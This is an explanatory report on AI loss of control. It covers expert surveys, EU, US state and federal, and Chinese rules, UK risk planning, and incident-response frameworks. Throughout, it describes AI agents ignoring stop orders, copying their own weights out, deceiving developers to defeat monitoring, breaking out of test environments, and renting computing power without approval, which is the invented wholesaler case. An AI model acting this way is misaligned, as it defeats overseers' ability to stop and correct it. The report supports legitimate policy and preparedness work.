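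If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 5% over five years. Nearly nine in ten respondents would therefore put the event in one of the top two rows of the British likelihood scale.

But the respondents may have had a different event in mind from the British planners. The question, as reported, was about AI outside human control and did not specify that control would be hard to regain. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many evidently expected a loss of control that humanity would survive and perhaps reverse.

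The sample also probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The institute recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. The breakouts of that summer cannot explain the high numbers, because the survey closed on 15 July and OpenAI did not disclose its incident until 21 July.

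The publicity for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) went further than the data. The headline claim was that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept, and about 34 of them fit that description, or 31% of the full sample. Of those asked for an acceptable level of risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

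Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and another 39% were sceptical. Deliberate misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats for 72%, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding decisions to AI. A few rejected the premise, and one wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Nine days after the survey came out, Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) described a senior defence official pushing back against rising fears about AI.

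### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. Both have contributed to the international assessment.

They distinguish what a technology can do from how people use it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to notice problems and adapt.

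Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, a system has only the power that people give it or fail to deny it, and organisations rarely trust a system with important decisions before it has proved reliable at lesser ones. Control therefore doesn't require perfectly aligned AI. Engineers can limit a system's permissions, audit its actions and build in automatic cut-offs, as they do for other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of catastrophe, and prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

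One reply is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026, and that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025. This is only a partial answer, because using a chatbot to draft emails does not mean giving up control of anything important.

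A stronger reply is that loss of control could begin inside an AI company, where new systems arrive first, so slow adoption elsewhere would offer no protection. Casper and Mindermann report that developers already use AI to automate major parts of safety work and oversight. If AI also speeds up the development of newer systems, institutions will have less time to adapt than they had with electricity.

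Narayanan and Kapoor's case also assumes that organisations will take sensible precautions. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This supports the view that ordinary engineering can do a great deal, but also shows that companies do not always use it. Casper and Mindermann conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

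## Loss of control in law and regulation, 2023–2026

Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but legislators could still require companies to investigate the risk and report certain events. By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws of this kind. The laws differ considerably in what they count as a loss of control, and none clearly requires a company to report an agent that ignored a stop order for a day but hurt nobody.

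### A summit phrase becomes European law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions control in recital 110 but does not define loss of control. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties. This one gives examples of "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models. Two of the examples repeat, almost word for word, phrases from non-binding documents that governments had agreed on in the autumn of 2023. The phrase about unintended issues of control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, and the one about models copying themselves or training other models comes from the G7 code.

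Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Article 55 does not list the risks, so a company could have argued that loss of control was too speculative to need assessing.

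The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) largely closed off that argument for companies that sign it. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies always to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
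- offensive cyber abilities
- harmful manipulation

The Code's definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full, concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, resistance to changes in goals, self-improvement, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Companies that signed the Code promised to assess a possibility Good had described sixty years earlier, that a machine could design its own successor. Because the Code treats self-improvement only as a possible source of the risk, a company that uses AI to build its next model has not lost control by doing so, but it has to consider whether it might.

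Passive loss of control fits the definition less well. If engineers can shut a model down but have stopped checking whether they should, they still have the ability the Code describes.

### What a developer has to do under the Code

The Code contains ten safety commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out in order. In practice they amount to the following steps:

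1. Write a framework for managing systemic risks and notify the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models.
2. Identify the risks and write a scenario for each.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model after release.
4. Compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk, and decide whether to go ahead.
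5. Add safeguards and protect the model from theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and keep the report up to date.
7. Make particular people responsible for the risks, report serious incidents, keep records and publish summaries.

For loss of control, a company might write a scenario in which an agent with access to the company's training computers starts a training run that nobody approved. The company would use a simulation to test whether the agent tries this, and estimate how often the agent might succeed in reality. If the risk were too high, the company could remove the agent's access to those computers and test again. CSET explains that the cycle repeats until every risk is acceptable.

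The fourth step is the weakest because the company writes the criteria. The third step isn't much stronger for this risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that regulators cannot rely much on current tests because the experiments are so artificial. It recommends testing what models do when they have a chance to deceive, in preference to asking models about themselves.

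Companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as such a breach. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring companies to report an active loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone.

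The Code names loss of control, but it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Article 55 still legally requires a company that does not sign to deal with systemic risk, and the company must show the Commission some other adequate way of doing so.

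The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### California makes injury the test

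California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have dealt with control more directly by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its opening findings mention loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk, alongside hacking and biological attacks, but the law doesn't define the term.

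Much of the law is about prevention. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage, for example through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

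A separate rule requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

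If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of equipment, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also used deception of the kind the law describes. Without an injury, the incident would not be a reportable loss of control, and the damage would fall short of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. The developer would have to report the incident if the agent had broken a technician's wrist, even if it had damaged only one cheap machine.

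The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. By comparison, the European ceiling for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion.

The authorities may learn more from employees than by threatening developers with fines. The law forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on these risks and tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no injury has occurred yet.

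### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislators originally passed a broader rule in June 2025. Their bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident nearly word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. It sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to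 report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, when the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

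On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement and the requirement to publish a framework take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

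Matching definitions let a company follow a single procedure in all three states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The drawback is that New York gave up a rule that would have covered some near misses.

### Federal proposals

No federal law requires AI companies to report a loss of control, and the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Two bills would change this, and both define the risk more broadly than the states do.

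In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and assess the likelihood of loss of control and other dangers. It defines these as systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

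Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, quote the bill's definition of loss of control. A system meets the definition if it does any one of seven things: acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals other than its operators', subverts oversight or shutdown, or behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity. On the most natural reading, only the last requires harm, so the definition, taken literally, covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

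The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a proposal, treats the subject much more briefly. It lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, with no mention of injury or damage. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had broken out of a test environment. A co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the breakout as the kind of incident that companies should not keep secret, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The breakout was probably not the reason for the wording, because a discussion draft from June had already dropped the states' requirement of actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed.

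Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state can do. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Developers would only have to report a loss of control that posed no such risk. The bill would also replace the three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

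By early September the bill had been referred to two committees but had not advanced further, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The federal defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the defence department to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee's work includes policy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, up to and including artificial general intelligence. This provision does not require AI companies to report a loss of control.

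### China and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework described a more dramatic danger than any of the Western laws. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles. The framework is guidance with no penalties, so it matters mainly as evidence that Chinese officials treat the risk as a proper subject for policy.

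When South Korea's science ministry opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, it listed potential loss of control among the risks the institute would study, along with the technology's limitations and human misuse. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks. This general duty might cover loss of control, but the act does not name it.

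### One agent under six definitions

| Text and status | What people lose | Is harm required? | Must recovery be impossible? | Is self-improvement named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (not a law) | Anyone's control over one or more systems | No | Nearly: no clear way back | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Reliable ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No | Yes |
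| California (in force), New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Control of a frontier model, undefined | Yes: death or injury | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Control of a frontier model, undefined | No | No | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Obedience to instructions, rules, limits or oversight | In one of seven alternatives | No | No |
| Chinese framework (guidance) | Human control, which AI tries to seize | No | No | No, but self-replication is |

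In a hypothetical case, an AI company uses an agent built on a frontier model to sort old records on the company's servers. An engineer orders the agent to stop at noon on Monday, but it continues until noon on Tuesday, when the engineer's colleagues cut off its access. The agent has not hurt anyone or damaged anything.

This is not a loss of control by the international assessment's definition, because the engineers had a clear way to regain control and used it. It isn't one under the Chinese framework either, unless the agent was trying to take power. It clearly meets the definition in the Risk Evaluation Act, because the agent acted contrary to an instruction. The company would probably have to report it within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill does not specify whether a temporary failure counts.

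Under the European Code, the case is evidence of the risk that the company must assess, because for a day people could not reliably shut the model down in the ordinary way. The company would not have to report it as a serious incident, because there was no harm and no security breach. In California, New York and Illinois, the case is not a reportable loss of control because nobody was injured.

Small changes to the story would alter these results. If the agent had told the engineer that it had stopped, the state laws' rule on deception might apply, but only if the lie showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company would make that judgement first. If a network fault had kept the order from reaching the agent, the engineers would still have been unable to stop it, but the agent would hardly have disobeyed them. If the records had been ambulance requests, and the agent's mistakes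 had delayed help until a patient's injury got worse, California would have required the company to report it within 15 days. The agent would have behaved the same way in that case, so under the state laws, whether officials hear about the behaviour depends on where the company was using the agent.

There is a practical case for requiring reports only when harm has occurred. Without that requirement, if a company ran 10 million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 carried on after a stop order, it would have to file 100 reports daily, and officials might miss the serious one. An injury is also much easier to establish than a loss of control. But people could not recover from the worst loss of control, and a rule that requires an injury may produce its first report too late to be useful. A better compromise would be to require prompt reports only for failures that lasted a certain time or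 involved powerful systems, and to collect the rest as statistics.

### Are the definitions too vague to enforce?

Stix and colleagues found no definition of loss of control that officials could readily act on. Existing definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than people or only sufficiently capable, whether they refer to control or oversight, and whether recovery must be impossible. Stix and colleagues fear that officials will raise false alarms over trivial events and miss real warnings, and they suggest distinguishing degrees of severity instead of setting a single threshold.

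The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related objection to a proposed federal framework, which left a government centre to develop methods for evaluating loss of control and recursive self-improvement. No methods have been agreed on yet, and the centre would develop them with the companies it would evaluate. The institute also warned that Congress might displace state laws before the federal system could function.

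A vague definition of loss of control matters most in laws that impose penalties. A duty to assess a risk can work with a broad definition, because the worst result is that a company investigates something harmless. A duty to report, enforced by fines, needs a clearer definition, and the state laws clearly define the injury but not the loss of control. If a hospital's AI agent ordered the wrong dose and a patient fell ill, the developer could call this an ordinary error, while a prosecutor could say that the agent acted outside its developer's control. The text of the California law does not settle which is right.

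The laws also let companies decide much of what goes into their safety policies. Chin and colleagues describe how these policies differ in their approach to loss of control. Meta concentrates on failures in its ability to understand and oversee its systems. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, and the Korean company NAVER reviews its models' capabilities after major improvements. California can enforce these promises because it fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but two companies could both comply while measuring different things.

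Still, other safety regulators manage without a single definition. Stix and colleagues report that "loss of control" has several meanings even within aviation. It can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. American car regulators use the term for a rotation that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path. Each meaning refers to something that investigators can observe. AI regulators could also define loss of control by observable events, such as an agent continuing to act for more than ten minutes after an authorised person orders it to stop. Such a rule would catch the agent in the records office but miss a system that obeyed every stop order while hiding what it was doing, so regulators would need several such rules.

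Even with a precise definition, someone has to check the reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would give officials no power to demand documents or testimony after an incident. In American aviation, staff who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, and a separate board investigates crashes and can compel evidence. The commentary also warns that reported escapes could fall because developers have trained their models not to try to escape, or because they have trained them to try only when nobody is watching.

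## Risk registers and emergency plans, 2023–2026

A report of an AI incident helps only if the official who receives it knows what to do next. By 2025 loss of control had appeared in speeches, summit texts and laws, but preparing for it is much harder than mentioning it. Britain has an unusually full public record of its attempt to prepare, partly because members of Parliament asked ministers about it directly.

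### Britain keeps AI among the chronic risks

Ministers wrote in the foreword to the UK government's 2023 *National Risk Register* that AI brought opportunities but also "a number of risks". The register covered acute risks. The Cabinet Office explained that it had left out chronic risks to keep the register usable for emergency planners, and that the government was creating a separate process for them. The government included AI in that process. In the autumn of the Bletchley summit, the science department also set up a Central AI Risk Function. According to the House of Lords Library, this unit works with AISI to coordinate efforts against AI risks, including loss of control.

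The new process led to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 risks. Officials did not score them for likelihood, because they thought probabilities less useful for slow problems that affect whole systems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might trigger one another. The chapter on frontier AI discusses biased outputs, fraud, disinformation, job losses and a possible arms race. It does not name loss of control, and comes closest with a remark that AI may outpace safety measures.

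This is odd, because the Government Office for Science helped write the analysis and in 2023 had published the bluntest official paper on losing control of AI. The AI chapter cites that paper once, as a source on how models can pass exams and make pictures.

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, discussed "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual speech on threats to Britain. He said that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film and was generally optimistic about technology, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. McCallum did not announce a plan, but he treated loss of control as something a security service should think about, although MI5 spends most of its time on terrorists and foreign spies.

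In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit either way. He cited the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI chapter does not mention loss of control, and a separate AI risk register kept by the science department, which he said did include such scenarios. He gave no details of what happens in them or who would respond.

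On 5 March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about how departments coordinated their preparations for a loss of control. He gave the same reply, word for word, to a second question about how his department defined the term and whether other departments shared that definition. The reply described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but it did not define the term or describe a mechanism for coordination. In a third answer that day, he said the government was preparing for AI risks that included "the possibility of very rapid progress". Ministers often avoid the question in written answers, so these replies do not prove that no mechanism existed. But if departments had agreed on a definition, quoting it would have been the easiest way to answer.

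### The register of July 2026

The government published its next register on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reported seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. It linked these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. In each case AI is a tool that criminals or hostile states might use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the water scenario, in which malware stops a company from seeing or controlling its own systems, and recovery takes months.

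Nothing the UK government published with the register presents loss of control over AI as an acute event. Officials did not mention it when they described additions to the register or listed the most significant risks, and the government's guide to the register again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. The public version omits some highly sensitive subjects, according to the guide, so the classified assessment may contain more.

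Loss of control could also enter British planning indirectly, one sector at a time. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk has to show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen it. The department responsible for power cuts, for example, should consider whether AI makes one more likely. But with this approach, nobody would be looking at an AI system that caused trouble in several sectors at once.

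The omission matters because, according to the UK government's 2026 report on resilience, the department responsible for a risk must also ensure that response and recovery plans exist. A risk missing from the register has no such department by default, and general plans for power cuts or shortages do not settle who may order a company to turn off its AI.

Ministers announced two further measures in July that might help. They are updating the "War Books", classified crisis plans last revised in 2004, and in 2027 they will hold the largest home defence exercise in decades. The exercise will test how the government copes with hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Its exact scenario is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it involves AI.

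### China and the United States

China's written plans go further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide emergency work into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

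Zhang and colleagues conclude from the list that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be right, but the phrase they cite doesn't specify what kind of incident officials have in mind. The guidelines cover threats such as AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. Loss of control appears more clearly in a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for extra precautions, and its "red lines" can halt a model's development or release.

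Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than to fire escapes. The comparison is apt because such rules make an emergency less likely but do not help people already in one.

American emergency planners approach loss of control over AI in terms of the damage it could cause. The Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use, sets a threshold of economic loss above which an event counts as national. An AI system could cross it like any other hazard. But the threshold doesn't make anyone responsible for stopping the system, and officials would know it had been crossed only after the losses had occurred. California's emergency office will at least learn of some incidents earlier, under the reporting law described in the previous section.

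The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, that included elements of a loss of control. The exercises offer some evidence of how American policymakers might cope. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that they revealed a real gap in knowledge about what the consequences would be.

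### When an incident becomes an emergency

The British government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study preparedness for loss of control. The resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), came out in July 2025, seven months before Narayan gave his answers. It found that there were "no clear thresholds" for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous and which warning signs mattered most, and AI companies had no consistent way of raising the alarm. RAND's leading recommendation was that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

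RAND's definition of loss of control is broader than the one used here. It covers any situation in which oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, even if people could regain control fairly easily.

To grade incidents, Stix and colleagues took 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and plotted them by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The plot suggested three degrees:

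- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the American threshold for a national event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people can still do it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in practice means human extinction.

It would be a deviation if an agent deleted a firm's files until someone shut it down, and a bounded loss of control if it disrupted payments in several countries for months. A minister can use this distinction to decide whether to call a company or convene the cabinet.

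Its weakness is that it uses economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. A system that nobody could stop but that had done little economic damage so far might therefore rank as a deviation, just when officials most need to act. There also seems to be a gap between the second and third degrees. Gruetzemacher points out that people might permanently lose control but survive, perhaps pushed to the margins of their own society. Stix and colleagues leave this kind of gradual disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.

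Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list indicators, the signs they would expect to see if a threat were growing, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those signs. The seven indicators for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of wrongly learned goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The last includes the possibility that systems might come to modify their own design or training. Analysts set a warning level based on the cases they find.

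| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Many incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and corrections fail, with large-scale harm |

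Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators had already appeared in both experiments and real products. By the table's criteria, the world was then at level 2 or higher.

Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe how much evidence has built up across the industry. That could help a government decide how much to spend on preparation, but it is less useful to an official who has to make an urgent decision about one system. Better monitoring would also tend to raise the level, since people would find more incidents even if AI systems had not become more dangerous. The levels also don't come with instructions, as flood warnings do. The institute planned to publish risk-reduction measures later.

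### Who would do what

Somani and colleagues divide the response into escalation and containment. They want AI developers to write down who must be told about a problem and in what order, and to rehearse the procedure regularly. They say governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. They also want developers to prepare quick, flexible ways to contain a system, because containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

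Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper starts after that point has passed. It considers only catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Where recovery is possible, Gruetzemacher recommends that responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks or electricity. They should then remove the threat before relaxing the containment, because the incident could otherwise start again.

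The right measures depend on the cause. If a system is working against the responders, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each with proper authorisation. If the cause is accidental, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers are better. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. The measures come in three classes:

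| Class | System working against responders | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic cut-offs and human approval at checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

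This is the most concrete of the proposals. Its distinction between causes is sound in principle but may be hard to apply at the start of an incident, because a faulty agent and a hostile one can look much the same for several hours. Gruetzemacher also counts long dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control. A circuit-breaker would help little in that case, since people who can no longer manage without a system would be harmed by the interruption itself. This passive loss of control needs slower measures, such as keeping staff in practice at the work that AI has taken over.

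In Britain, it is also unclear who could give the orders. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, examined the country's preparedness for AI emergencies in September 2025. TIME reports that the think tank concluded the government lacked the necessary powers. It wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to AI models during an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations in the gravest cases, but they would have to draft them during the incident.

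### An invented incident, hour by hour

The following case shows what a fairly good plan would have to settle. A British wholesaler uses an AI agent to schedule medicine deliveries to 40 hospitals. The agent is built on an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. The wholesaler rents its computers from a cloud company.

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an engineer at the cloud company notices that the wholesaler's account is renting twenty times its usual computing power and phones the wholesaler. The engineer works for neither the government nor an AI developer, so a plan that assigned duties only to those two would have left out the person who gave the first warning.

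By 3 a.m. the wholesaler's duty manager has found that nobody approved the rental. She orders the agent to stop, but ten minutes later it is still working. Her company's plan treats this as an emergency whatever the reason, so she does not have to decide whether the agent is hostile or broken. She has the authority to suspend the company's account without waking the chief executive, and does so. The bills then show that the agent has also been renting computers from a second company, in Singapore.

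At 4 a.m. she starts making calls, beginning with the hospitals because they expect deliveries at 7. Most have two days' stock of ordinary drugs, but some cancer treatments arrive on the day patients need them. The wholesaler has kept a printed copy of last week's schedule, which drivers can use. Without the printout, suspending the agent at 3 a.m. might have harmed patients, and the manager would have had good reason to hesitate.

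She also calls AISI, whose staff understand such systems but cannot order a company to do anything. By 6 a.m. the matter has reached the COBR Directorate, the part of the Cabinet Office that manages national crises. Officials there must choose a lead department. The science department is responsible for AI and the health department for medicines, so each could reasonably expect the other to take charge. A good plan would have settled this months earlier, perhaps by assigning the science department to stop the agent and the health department to keep hospitals supplied.

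At 8 a.m. the officials ask the company in Singapore to shut down the rented computers. British ministers cannot compel it to, and the company wants to be sure the request is genuine. A call between the two governments solves the problem, and the company cuts off the agent at noon, ten hours after the first alert.

Confirming the recovery takes longer. Investigators cannot directly rule out that a copy of the agent is still running, so they look for traces a copy would probably leave. They check payments from the wholesaler's accounts and ask other cloud companies about rentals in its name. The wholesaler replaces every password the agent could use before reconnecting anything. After three days without unexplained activity, the investigators declare the incident over. The wholesaler should not make that decision alone, since it loses money every day its normal system is off.

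Stix and colleagues would presumably class the case as a deviation, since the damage is small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would place it at level 2, as an isolated incident in real use. The steps taken resemble the mildest class in Gruetzemacher's table. The case would not be a loss of control in the strict sense. The duty manager could not have known any of this at 5 a.m.

If the agent had used a model that ran only on the model developer's computers, the developer could have stopped every copy of the agent at 3 a.m. by refusing its requests.

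### False alarms and the price of a shutdown

The duty manager was right to act, but most such alarms will be false. Suppose a country has 100,000 agents in important services, and monitors raise a false alarm about each one once every ten years. That makes 10,000 false alarms a year, or 27 a day. If there are also ten real incidents a year, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. With so many false alarms, staff will soon stop taking them seriously, which is itself a step towards passive loss of control.

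How certain officials should be before a shutdown depends on what it costs. If a shutdown costs C, a real incident left alone would cost L, and the shutdown works with probability q, then shutting down is worthwhile on average when the chance p that the alarm is real satisfies

p > C / (qL)

If a shutdown costs £20 million and always works, and the possible loss is £2 billion, a shutdown is worthwhile only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. A one-in-a-thousand chance is well below that. But if a quick check, such as phoning the customer and pausing the agent's purchases, rules out 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 500 false alarms and ten real incidents remain. The chance that a remaining alarm is real is then about 2%, so a shutdown becomes worthwhile.

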